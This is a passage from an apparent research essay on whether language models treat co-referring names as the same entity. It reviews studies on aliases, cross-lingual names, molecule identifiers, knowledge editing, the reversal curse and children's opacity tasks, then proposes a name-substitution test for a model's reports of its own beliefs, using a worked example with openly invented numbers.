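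The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names. Each pair has a canonical name, which is the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, and one alternative name. Swapping one name for the other doesn't change the relation or the correct answer. For example, a model has to answer both "What is David Guetta's occupation?" and "What is Jack Back's occupation?", where Jack Back is a pseudonym of Guetta's.

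In a preliminary test on a different dataset, PopQA, the researchers gave 14,489 such pairs to Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. The model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other in 23.7 per cent of the pairs.

| | Canonical name right | Canonical name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative name right | 4,285 | 608 |
| Alternative name wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The headline figure understates the effect of names. Most of the agreement comes from pairs that the model got wrong under both names, which provide little evidence about whether the name matters. The model was right under at least one name in 7,714 pairs, and in 44 per cent of those it was right under only one.

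In the 608 pairs at the top right, only the alternative name worked. RedirectQA has similar cases. For example, Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly gave soccer as the sport of Pepillo II, who is the same man. So the name people treat as standard is not always the one that lets a model recall a fact. Some of these cases may be lucky guesses, though, because soccer is a good guess for any athlete's sport.

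Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on RedirectQA and found such changes in every class of model. Spelling variants caused the fewest. These share nearly all their characters with the original name, as "J M Coetzee" does with "J. M. Coetzee". Aliases and abbreviations caused many more, and initialisms were especially hard. An alias may give no hint of the usual name, as with "Jack Back" for "David Guetta". Common errors, such as misspellings, fell in between. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones of the same family. Rewording the questions left the pattern much the same.

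The researchers also asked whether models learn facts separately for each name. For the ten models with public training data, they estimated how often each entity appears in the training text under any name (*E*) and how often it appears under the particular name in the question (*S*). If each name had its own separate store of facts, only *S* should predict accuracy, *A*. If facts belonged entirely to the entity, only *E* should. As *E* and *S* are themselves correlated, the researchers used partial correlations. ρ(*E*, *A* | *S*) is the correlation between *E* and *A* after removing whatever *S* predicts linearly, with all frequencies on a logarithmic scale. For Pythia-12B, the results were:

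| | Canonical names | Alternative names |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(*E*, *A* \| *S*) | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| ρ(*S*, *A* \| *E*) | −0.009 | 0.064 |

Text that calls the man David Guetta seems to help the model answer questions about Jack Back, but the frequency of "Jack Back" also matters a little. Nishida and colleagues conclude that factual memory is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant". That description seems right, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. *E* may also reflect something else, such as how easy it is to guess facts about famous people. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the frequency of the particular name predicted accuracy for alternative names better than *E* did.

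When the study appeared in April 2026, most of the models it tested were old or small. GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model, was released in 2024, and Qwen 3, the newest, was released in 2025. The rates may be quite different in the strongest current models.

### Names in other languages

Kripke's Pierre has conflicting opinions about one city under its French and English names. Most multilingual tests can't isolate this kind of effect, because they translate the whole question. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, translated only the name. In English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", they replaced "Paris" with the city's name in one of 52 other languages and compared the model's most likely continuations. They started from Frege's principle that what a sentence conveys depends on what its parts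 refer to, so they counted any change in the continuations as a fault. This is reasonable for sentences about Paris, though Frege made an exception for sentences about what people believe.

The continuations agreed less for languages unlike English. In two of the three kinds of model, the biggest factor was whether the language uses the Latin alphabet. Larger models did only a little better. For Arabic and Tamil names, agreement within the network was close to what the researchers found when they deleted the name. The models may have got very little from these names. If so, the names did not give them a second way of thinking about Paris.

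Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models can connect an entity's names in different languages. They asked 12 models 2,619 factual questions in 17 languages and had them translate each fact's subject and object. They counted a fact as aligned between two languages if the model got at least one of these translations right, in either direction. Models that aligned more entities were more consistent across languages. When a fact wasn't aligned, the model answered correctly in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time.

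But alignment was far from enough, since the largest Gemma model aligned more than 99 per cent of facts and answered only 64 per cent correctly in both languages. The other 36 per cent include facts the model didn't know in either language, so not all of them are conflicts between languages. Of the facts it got right in at least one language, it got about 78 per cent right in both. These figures imply that roughly half of the 36 per cent were wrong in both languages and half were right in only one.

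Putting the English name in brackets after the original helped all 12 models. For the largest OLMo 2 model in the study, consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.55. We can't conclude that the model had already stored the link between the two names, because the brackets would also supply that link to a model that lacked it.

Some failures happen after the model has found the right answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) studied two older models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, using the logit lens, which reads a provisional next word from the activations at each layer. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 favoured "Ottawa", in English, in its middle layers but answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to measure how common this is in Llama-3.2-3B. In 21.7 per cent of the model's errors, the correct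 English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to translate it. In the rest, the correct English answer never came top. Adding two fixed vectors to the activations, one to encourage translation and one to encourage recall, raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Different answers in two languages are therefore not good evidence that a model stores two different opinions.

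### One molecule, three identifiers

A newer study, *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026), comes closer to separating knowledge that two names refer to the same thing from use of that knowledge. Saadi and Wang tested seven models on 896 drug molecules. Each molecule has an everyday name such as "aspirin", a systematic chemical name and a SMILES string, which represents its atoms and bonds as text. The paper appeared in October 2026, but its models are no newer than those in RedirectQA.

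ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised for chemistry, correctly identified what a drug treats for 38.8 per cent of the molecules when the question used the everyday name. Accuracy fell to 2.2 per cent with the systematic name and 2.1 per cent with the SMILES string. When the question was whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, the model did better with the SMILES string (94.6 per cent) than with the everyday name (76.7 per cent). The other six models showed the same reversal. A SMILES string describes the molecule's structure, so a model can identify the ring from the string. Medical texts, where a model would learn what a drug treats, generally use the everyday name.

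The results matter most for molecules the model could identify from the string. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could produce the correct everyday name from the string for 62 molecules. Of these, it gave the correct medical use for 25 (40.3 per cent) when given the name, but for only 2 (3.2 per cent) when given the string. So for at least 23 molecules, the model could get from the string to the name and from the name to the medical use, but not directly from the string to the use. The sample is small, and an older ChemDFM model showed a weaker contrast on 72 molecules, with 19.4 per cent correct from the name and 8.3 per cent from the string. The general-purpose models could each name at most seven molecules from their strings, too few to draw any conclusion about them from this comparison.

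Saadi and Wang also put the string for one molecule next to the name of another. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B then usually identified the molecule as the one named, but answered the question about benzene rings for the molecule in the string. When asked directly whether the name and string matched, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 per cent of wrong names that belonged to structurally similar molecules.

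In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from the end of a prompt with the everyday name into the matching prompt with the string. This made the correct answer much more likely, while activations from a different molecule made it less likely. They take this as causal evidence that the name produces a state that the string does not. But by the middle of the network, the copied activations may already contain the answer, which makes the result weaker evidence about identity.

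Finally, they trained a small add-on for each molecule so that the model's predictions from the string alone would match those it made when it also saw the name. The training used no medical facts as labels. The number of facts that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could retrieve from the string rose from 0.05 to 0.87 per molecule. A model can therefore learn to connect the string to facts it already stores without being taught the facts again, at least when each molecule is trained separately.

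### Changing a fact under one name

We can also change what a model says about an entity under one name and see whether its answers under another name change too. This uses knowledge editing, which alters particular facts in a trained model. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, edited models to give the musician Prince an extra sibling, then asked about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson. They tested many facts with several editing methods on five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The change carried over to the other name in at least 86.8 per cent of cases in every setting. The models were much less reliable on facts that followed logically from the edit. With one method and model, accuracy on these was 5.5 per cent for popular entities.

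The high figure for aliases may be misleadingly high. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. This excluded names under which the model couldn't find the original fact, which are the names most likely to expose a failure.

Later work still uses the test but gives reasons for caution. Some editing methods treat part of the network as a memory, in which a vector for the subject, called a key, retrieves the stored fact. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that when a subject is rephrased, the similarity between its old and new keys usually falls below 0.4, where identical keys score 1.0, and sometimes falls to the level of a random key. The new wording may therefore not retrieve the edited fact. *UniEdit* (2025) includes separate tests for aliases of the subject and of the object. *Knowledge Editing for Masked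 Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the test of Cohen and colleagues, but warns that the number of edits that qualify ranges from 18 to 99 out of 100, so scores from different models are not comparable.

Molecules are a harder case. Saadi and Wang changed a drug's medical use under its everyday name, then asked about it using its SMILES string. As a baseline, they measured how often the new answer also appeared for unrelated molecules. In six of eight combinations of model and editing method, they found no reliable transfer above that baseline. The largest transfer was 13 percentage points above it, in Llama-3.1-8B edited with a method called ROME. So edits seem to follow an entity across names that the model already connects well, but often not across others.

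### When a model knows that two names co-refer

To interpret a model's different answers about two names, we need to check whether it knows they refer to the same entity, and a simple yes-or-no question is a poor check. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model mostly answered no, so it was right for 33.4 per cent of true pairs and 71.1 per cent of false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 52.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random answers.

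A model may deny that two names belong to the same person even when it has relevant information. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Entity, Different Script* with 601 pairs, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. When they asked in Marathi and wrote both names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.5 per cent of the true pairs. With the names in Latin letters, it accepted 35.1 per cent. It rejected nearly all false pairs in both scripts. Gemma-2-2b accepted most pairs, true or false.

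Let *m* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model says yes when *m* > 0. For Qwen, *m* was usually higher for true pairs than for false ones, but below zero for both. The researchers chose a constant *c* on one set of pairs and applied the rule

say yes if *m* + *c* > 0

to 120 others. Balanced accuracy for the Devanagari names rose from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. The model's scores thus contained much more information about which names go together than its answers did.

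Some of that information may simply be that the names look alike. On the same pairs, a simple comparison of spelling reached 93.3 per cent. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, the spelling comparison fell to 79.6 per cent, while a classifier trained on the model's activations reached 90.8 per cent. This suggests that the activations contain information beyond spelling, though it may reflect only the model's familiarity with the names.

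Whether a model can recall a fact can also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on made-up statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the name came first in training, the model could often give the description if asked about the name. When asked who fitted the description, it was right 0 per cent of the time and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on 30 paraphrases of each fact did not help. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people: it could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. The models could answer in both directions when the statement was in the prompt.

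Later work has found remedies for the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 per cent right on a task where Llama got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved reverse recall by training models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, doubt that such training makes a model store both directions as one fact. They trained models to fill in missing words, which worked only if the missing words sometimes included the name the model would later have to recall. Inside the trained models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and they found no consistent linear step from one to the other. This suggests that the models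 stored the two directions separately.

"Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is an identity statement, since it says that a name and a description refer to the same person. A model may therefore pass an identity check that starts from the name and fail one that starts from the description. Lois, by contrast, doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent whichever name she starts from.

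### Which differences resemble Lois's

The table covers each combination of whether the model passes an identity check and whether its answers differ. It assumes the check runs in both directions and corrects for a bias towards yes or no.

| | Same answer under both names | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the identity check** | The fact follows the entity, or the model learned it under each name | Failed recall under one name |
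| **Fails the identity check** | The model learned the fact twice, or guessed | Lois's case, or ignorance of one name |

Lois belongs at the bottom right, but a model can fail the check and give different answers without being like her. She has a lot of information about each of the two "men". She knows where Clark Kent works and what he looks like, and has reasons for thinking that he can't fly. Pythia-12B answered that Jack Back is an actor. If that was just a guess about an unfamiliar name, the model had only one way of thinking about Guetta. To tell these cases apart, we could ask other questions under each name. A model in Lois's position should do better with both names than with an invented one, and should give the same conflicting answers when we reword the original question.

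The 23 or more molecules belong at the top right. The model could identify each molecule and knew its medical use, but didn't connect the two. A person might know that Mark Twain was Sam Clemens and not think of it when somebody mentions Clemens. Unlike Lois, that person has made a mistake given what she already knows. Many of the cross-language failures probably belong here too, since the largest Gemma model could translate at least one of the names in nearly every fact. That study's check was lenient, though, and translating the object correctly doesn't show that the model recognised the subject.

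The left-hand column is also ambiguous. A model that has read separately that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is a DJ will give the same answer for both names without connecting them. Editing the fact under one name could reveal this, because the answer under the other name would not change.

We can't place the RedirectQA pairs in the table because Nishida and colleagues ran the identity check on only one of their 13 models, a weak one, and reported the results by category of name instead of matching them to the model's answers on each pair. An experimenter who selected pairs just because a model's answers differed could therefore end up studying mainly forgotten facts and unfamiliar names. In those cases, the model doesn't have two ways of thinking about one thing that could get mixed up in its belief reports.

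## Substitution tests run on children and on early language models

Lois can think of one man in two ways without knowing anything about how beliefs work. Understanding that someone else may know a thing under one description but not another requires a further ability. Psychologists have tested when children acquire this ability, and a few researchers have tested whether language models have it. In both fields, subjects sometimes succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to understanding beliefs, so the controls are as important as the scores.

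### Heinz and the eraser

In a 1987 study, the psychologist James Russell told children a story in which a man with curly red hair stole George's watch. George didn't know what the thief looked like. Russell asked the children whether we could say that George was thinking that he had to find the man with the curly red hair. Children found questions like this hard until they were about 6 to 8. But the question is about what we can say, so they may have struggled more with the wording than with George's thoughts.

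Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson avoided this problem in 1998 by asking children what someone would do. An experimenter showed a child a rubber die and demonstrated that it was also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz, who had missed the demonstration and couldn't tell by looking that the die was an eraser, then watched the experimenter put the die in one box and an ordinary eraser in another. Children aged 4 to 6 mostly said Heinz didn't know that the die was an eraser. But when asked where he would go to get an eraser, they chose the die as often as the ordinary eraser.

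Children usually pass the standard false-belief test at about 4. In that test, Max puts his chocolate in one box, someone moves it to another while he is away, and the child has to say where Max thinks it is. Children don't reliably pass tasks like the Heinz one until 6 or 7. Their mistake with Heinz looks like the inference about Lois. It goes from "Heinz knows that the die is in the box" and "the die is an eraser" to "Heinz knows that an eraser is in the box."

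### Conceptual deficit or task demands

Apperly and Robinson thought that the children's understanding of belief was incomplete. On their account, a child predicting what Heinz will do asks of each box whether he knows there is an eraser in it. This can mean that he knows about an object that is in fact an eraser (the de re reading), which is true of both boxes, or that he knows the object is an eraser, which is true of only one. Children who can't yet think of knowledge as partial have only the de re reading available.

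The rival explanation is that the children understand beliefs but the task is too demanding, because they have to remember two objects and "an eraser" could mean either. In *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (2015), Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues tried to remove these difficulties by using a single object. One of their toys was a bunny that became a carrot when turned inside out. A puppet called Susi saw the bunny go into the first box and left. The experimenter turned it into a carrot and put it back. Susi returned and watched the carrot being moved to the second box. The child was then asked where Susi would look for her bunny. The right answer is the first box, because Susi doesn't know that the carrot is the bunny.

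The abstract reports 119 children aged 3 to 6 across three experiments, but the samples add up to 109. The new task was about as hard as a standard false-belief test. In the first experiment's main group of 20 children, 15 passed the standard test, 14 passed the first trial with a reversible toy, and 12 passed both. The third experiment replaced the reversible toys with objects such as a pen that was also a rattle, because a child might have thought that a carrot was hiding inside a bunny. The results were similar.

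The first experiment included two control groups to check that children weren't simply naming the first box every time. One group said where Susi would look for the carrot. In the other, Susi had watched the toy change, so she knew where her bunny was. The second box was the right answer for both groups, and both chose it more often than chance.

The control groups' results are less reassuring when split by performance on the standard false-belief test. On the first trial with toys like the bunny, 15 of the 19 children who failed that test answered correctly, but only 10 of the 21 who passed it did. Some children who pass may have learned a rule that people look for a thing where they last put it, which gives the right answer in the main group but the wrong one in the control groups. The numbers are small, and the later experiments can't settle whether children use this rule because they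 left out these control groups.

Gut, Haman and colleagues (2020) also object, in *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, that the experimenter had told the children they were playing a trick on Susi, and a young child may expect the victim of a trick to look in the wrong place. The results of the carrot question partly address this objection, because the experimenter mentioned the trick there too and most of the children still chose correctly.

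Gut and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with 120 and 75 children, and made the false-belief and opacity tasks as alike as they could. In the false-belief task, a chocolate box turned out to contain pencils, and the child had to say whether someone outside the room knew this. The opacity tasks asked a question with the same grammar about an object or person with two identities. In the second experiment, children answered by choosing stickers instead of using names. Some chose from a set with two different stickers for each identity, which also brought the problem of double labels into the false-belief task.

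Children still passed the false-belief task earlier. Scores on the two opacity tasks were also more closely related to each other than to false-belief scores. Gut and colleagues conclude that children move from a coarse-grained to a fine-grained understanding of belief. To pass a false-belief test, a child only has to see that somebody can be wrong about the world. Heinz knows where the die is and isn't wrong about anything, but he lacks one description of the die.

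### Mental files

Mental files theory gives a more specific account of the children's mistake. On this theory, a child who has learned about the die keeps two linked files on it, one headed "die" and one headed "eraser". The child also opens files for Heinz, called vicarious files, to track what he thinks. Heinz should get only a "die" file for this object, but when he sees it, a child who already knows it is an eraser opens an "eraser" file for him too. Heinz then has two "eraser" files, one for each box, and the child picks between them at random. The child can still say that Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser, because that information is missing from Heinz's "die" file.

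The theory predicts that performance will dip only if Heinz sees the object and the child already knows both of its uses at that moment, because only then should the child open the extra file. If Heinz only hears "a die", the child should open one file, with that heading. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, tested this with 129 children aged about 3 to 7. Heinz either saw the die or sat behind a screen and heard where it was, before or after the child learned that it was also an eraser.

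The prediction concerned 70 children who passed the standard false-belief test but failed a harder one, which asks what Max will say if someone asks whether he knows where his chocolate is. When Heinz saw the die after the children had learned its second use, 47 per cent of them chose the right box, compared with at least 73 per cent in each of the other three conditions. In all four conditions, children who failed both tests scored close to 50 per cent and those who passed both scored at least 75 per cent.

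Neither the ambiguity of "an eraser" nor a general inability to think of knowledge as partial, the simplest explanations on both sides, explains why only one condition was hard. The phrase was equally ambiguous in all four conditions, and Heinz knew the object only as a die in each. The evidence is weaker for the theory's claim about how children outgrow the mistake. Huemer and colleagues link outgrowing it to mastering beliefs about beliefs, but the children who had done so were also older. After adjusting for age and vocabulary, the improvement was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

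In tests of models, the order of events matters as well as the facts. A prompt that first explains that two names refer to the same thing and then describes what Heinz sees may be harder for a model than one that gives the same information in the reverse order.

### An opacity test for GPT-2 and BERT

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, ran the best-controlled early test on language models. They began with a formal definition of an opaque context. Let *l* and *r* be the words to the left and right of a gap in a sentence, and let ⟦*e*⟧ be what an expression *e* means on its own. The context is opaque if two expressions *e*₁ and *e*₂ both make sense in the gap and

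⟦*e*₁⟧ = ⟦*e*₂⟧ but ⟦*l e*₁ *r*⟧ ≠ ⟦*l e*₂ *r*⟧.

In "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero", *l* is "Lois Lane believes" and *r* is "is a hero". The meaning of a name on its own is its referent, and the meaning of a sentence is the set of conditions under which it is true.

Wu and colleagues then proved that no language with such contexts can give every expression a fixed meaning. Suppose that meanings were fixed, and that a function *f* combined the meanings of the parts into the meaning of the sentence. Then

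⟦*l e*₁ *r*⟧ = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦*e*₁⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦*e*₂⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = ⟦*l e*₂ *r*⟧,

which contradicts the definition. Frege's theory fits this result, since it lets a name's referent shift inside a belief report. Salmon would deny that the two sentences about Lois have different truth conditions, so on his view this would not be an example of an opaque context.

The experiment used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a name or a matching description. For example, "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" differ in meaning, because she may not know that he went to space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. The final dataset kept only languages, religions and capital cities, so it has no pairs like the Gagarin one. Its opaque verbs, which are verbs where swapping the name for the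 description can change the meaning, included "wants", "hopes" and "intends" but not "believes".

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. For each model, they kept only the facts it could complete correctly, such as "The official language of Laos is known as ...". This checks the identity in only one direction, from the description to the name. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether the sentences in each pair were equivalent.

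The probe scored 100 per cent for both models, but it could have achieved this by detecting verbs such as "wants". To remove this shortcut, the researchers joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" preserves the meaning, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" changes it. Because every sentence contained both kinds of verb, the probe had to track which clause had changed. Its accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50. With GPT-2-XL, it classified 85.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs correctly but only 15.5 per cent of the others, because it labelled most pairs equivalent regardless of which clause had changed.

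The perfect score was clearly misleading, but the chance score doesn't show that the models lacked the distinction. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues trained a model similar to BERT on an artificial language of logical formulas. A simple probe scored 50.1 per cent at deciding whether two formulas had the same truth value, yet the model gave the right truth value for about 95 per cent of formulas. A more powerful probe recovered some of the information that the simple one missed, but the researchers didn't try it on the English sentences.

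The researchers also trained the language models themselves on the two-clause task. Even 10,000 examples made no difference, but with enough examples, accuracy approached 100 per cent for both models. They acknowledge that the models may have learned another shortcut.

### Later tests

Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, tested how RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, interprets pronouns. Suppose someone says, "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her." "Her" can mean the dentist only if there is a real dentist, which requires the de re reading. So the model should be more likely to take "her" to mean Mary after "believes" than after a perception verb such as "sees". With "that dentist", only the de re reading is available, so the verb should hardly matter. RoBERTa did favour Mary more after verbs like "believes", and more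 after "a" than after "that". But the verb mattered about as much with "that dentist" as with "a dentist", so the model had learned each cue but not how they combine.

Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, tried a few substitutions by hand on a chat model. When told that John liked films about Billy the Kid, the model accepted that he loved films about William H. Boney, the same man. When told that Mary had taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16, it accepted that she had taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. These are single prompts with no controls, so we don't know whether the model would have rejected any conclusion. The conclusion about John is also true if we read it de re.

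No one seems to have published a repeat of Wu and colleagues' experiment on a current model. Broader tests show that models have improved a great deal at reasoning about other people's mental states. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models questions based on 46 psychological tasks. The best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80 per cent overall, and average accuracy on questions from well-established tasks was mostly between 90 and 100 per cent. The benchmark covers false beliefs about what an object is, but only where one thing looks like another, not where one thing has two names. A current model might well solve the Heinz task, but it could be recalling the answer, because psychologists have been writing about the task since 1998.

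The dispute about competence and task demands also extends to language models. In a familiar story, a bag's label is wrong about what is inside. When researchers changed the story to make the bag transparent, models still predicted a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that traced many such errors to gaps in models' knowledge of the world, such as what people can see through a transparent bag, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

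GPT-4o showed something like the incoherence of the children in the Heinz task. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked it to predict which of two containers a character would open, given what he believed and wanted, and separately to infer his beliefs or desires from what he did. The two sets of answers were not very consistent with each other. Its predictions also changed when the researchers retold the problem as a choice between two film screenings, and predictions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. The researchers ran these tests in November 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

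### Controls and the missing first person

Both fields had to rule out several ways of getting a misleading result.

| Possible problem | Control with children | Control with models |
|---|---|---|
| The subject doesn't know that the terms co-refer | The experimenter demonstrates both uses or identities | Wu and colleagues kept only facts the model could complete |
| The subject gives one answer regardless | Rakoczy and colleagues included groups for whom the other box was right | Wu and colleagues scored equivalent and non-equivalent pairs separately |
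| A word in the question gives the answer away | Gut and colleagues used the same grammar in both kinds of task | Wu and colleagues put both kinds of verb in every sentence |
| The subject loses track of the story | Children also say where the object was at first | None in Wu and colleagues' test, which had no story |

These tests all concern someone else's belief or desire, or the meaning of a sentence about one. In the Heinz task, the child knows that the die is an eraser and has to work out what follows for someone who doesn't. Lois doesn't need that skill to report her own belief. She could truthfully say "I believe that Superman can fly" at an age when she would fail the Heinz task, because she chooses the words. Similarly, a model might fail every opacity test and still report its own beliefs under the right names, or it might pass them all and give reports that keep only what the beliefs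 are about.

Gut and colleagues did include first-person questions. For example, after showing children the pencils in the chocolate box, they asked whether the children had known beforehand that the pencils were there. But the question was about what the child used to know, and the experimenter chose the words, so the answer can't show which description the child would use to report a present belief.

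## A substitution test for a model's reports of its own beliefs

An experimenter could test how much detail a model's belief reports keep by swapping names in questions about the model's own beliefs and comparing the results with its answers about the world. Nobody seems to have published a complete test of this kind. The design below is a proposal, and the numbers in its worked example are invented, but several of its controls come from experiments on related questions.

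### Questions and pairs

Take two terms, *a* and *b*, and a property, *F*. For example, *a* could be "Pelé", *b* the same man's full name, "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", and *F* being a footballer. The experimenter needs five things from the model:

1. An identity check, such as "Are Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento the same person?", which should run in both directions and include false pairs
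2. A first-order answer under *a*: "Is Pelé a footballer?"
3. A first-order answer under *b*
4. A belief report under *a*: "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?"
5. A belief report under *b*

Each question gets its own session, because in a shared conversation the model could repeat an earlier answer or guess that the names are related from being asked about both. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which compares the preferences behind a model's decisions with the model's reports of them, also collects the reports in a separate context window.

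A model may reach different opinions in separate sessions by chance. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning about a case, then continued the reasoning from the same point in independent branches. They found that the models' beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning. The experimenter should therefore ask each question many times, with reasoning mode off or limited, and compare the most common answers.

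The format of a question can also change the answer. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small version of the OLMo 2 model whether it was conscious, and it said no 23 times out of 25. When it had to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites other work in which self-reports change with the framing even though the task stays the same. The test should therefore use the same format for both names. Each question should also have a negated version, as in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*. A model that says yes to both "Do you believe that Pelé is a footballer?" and "Do you believe that Pelé is not a footballer?" is only agreeing with the questioner.

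The experimenter classifies each report as belief, disbelief or no opinion. Two reports count as different only if their classifications differ, so a model gets no credit for repeating the name in the question.

The test needs four kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same term, rephrased question | "Is Pelé a footballer?" and "Is it true that Pelé is a footballer?" | How much verdicts vary anyway |
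| Synonyms | "sofa" and "couch" | The effect of changing a word but not the way of thinking |
| Co-referring terms with different modes of presentation | "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" | The effect of changing the way of thinking but not the referent |
| Terms with different referents | "Pelé" and "Mozart" | The effect of changing the referent |

Wu and colleagues avoided pairs like "Superman" and "Clark Kent" partly because such pairs are hard to collect, but Nishida and colleagues have since made thousands of names that refer to the same things available in RedirectQA.

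Whether a pair is synonymous or only co-referring can vary by model, so a dictionary isn't enough to classify it. "Furze" and "gorse" are synonyms, but Penny thinks of the plant differently under each name. The synonym group should include only pairs that the model treats as interchangeable in the identity check and in a range of first-order questions. For the co-referring group, the model should know something about the referent under each name. Otherwise, the results will mostly reflect its unfamiliarity with some of the names.

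### What three hypotheses predict

Suppose the model says that Pelé is a footballer but that Edson Arantes do Nascimento isn't. If its reports of its beliefs keep their specific content, it will also say that it believes the first claim and not the second. If the reports keep only what the beliefs are about, it will give the same answer for both names, since they refer to the same man.

On the third hypothesis, the reports depend on the wording of the question and not on any belief. For example, the model might claim to have beliefs about people with familiar-sounding names and no opinion about the rest. Its reports would then change with the wording, whether or not its first-order answers changed.

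| How often the reports differ | Fine content | Referents only | Echoed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same term, rephrased question | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Synonyms | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Co-referring terms, answers agree | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Co-referring terms, answers differ | Usually | Rarely | Often |
| Different referents, answers differ | Usually | Usually | About as often as for synonyms |

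A model's reports could follow a referent across two names even when its answers don't. Lois couldn't do this, because she doesn't know that the two names she uses refer to one man. But Gopal and colleagues, and Saadi and Wang, found that models can contain links between names and often fail to use them. If a model used such a link only when writing reports, it would say that it believes Edson Arantes do Nascimento is a footballer, even though it gets the first-order question wrong.

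The experimenter should analyse pairs that pass the identity check separately from pairs that fail it, because only the pairs that fail can put the model in Lois's position.

### The score and a worked example

We can summarise the results for co-referring pairs in one number:

score = P(reports differ | answers differ) − P(reports differ | answers agree)

The score is 1 if the reports differ exactly when the answers do, and 0 if there is no connection. Subtracting the second term stops a model from scoring well just because its reports change all the time.

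Imagine three models, each tested on 100 co-referring pairs. For each model, the first-order answers differ on 30 pairs and agree on 70.

| Model | Reports differ, out of 30 pairs with differing answers | Reports differ, out of 70 pairs with agreeing answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 (0.90) | 4 (0.06) | 0.84 |
| B | 3 (0.10) | 4 (0.06) | 0.04 |
| C | 20 (0.67) | 45 (0.64) | 0.02 |

Model A behaves as we would expect if reports track fine-grained content. Models B and C have almost the same score, but B hardly ever changes its report, while C changes it on about two thirds of pairs whatever its answers are.

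The raw rates differ between B and C but don't explain either one's reports. B's reports may track referents, or B may say yes to nearly everything. C may be echoing the wording, or it may think of the referents in different ways that yes-or-no answers are too crude to detect, as with Pat, who is only slightly less sure that furze is gorse than that furze is furze. We can distinguish these explanations using the synonyms and the terms with different referents. Suppose we test 100 pairs of each kind, choosing different-referent pairs on which the first-order answers always differ.

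| Model | Reports differ on synonyms | Reports differ on different referents | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 92 | Reports track referents only |
| B | 5 | 6 | B says yes to nearly everything |
| C | 64 | 66 | Reports echo the wording |
| C | 5 | 92 | The names differ for C in a way its answers don't show |

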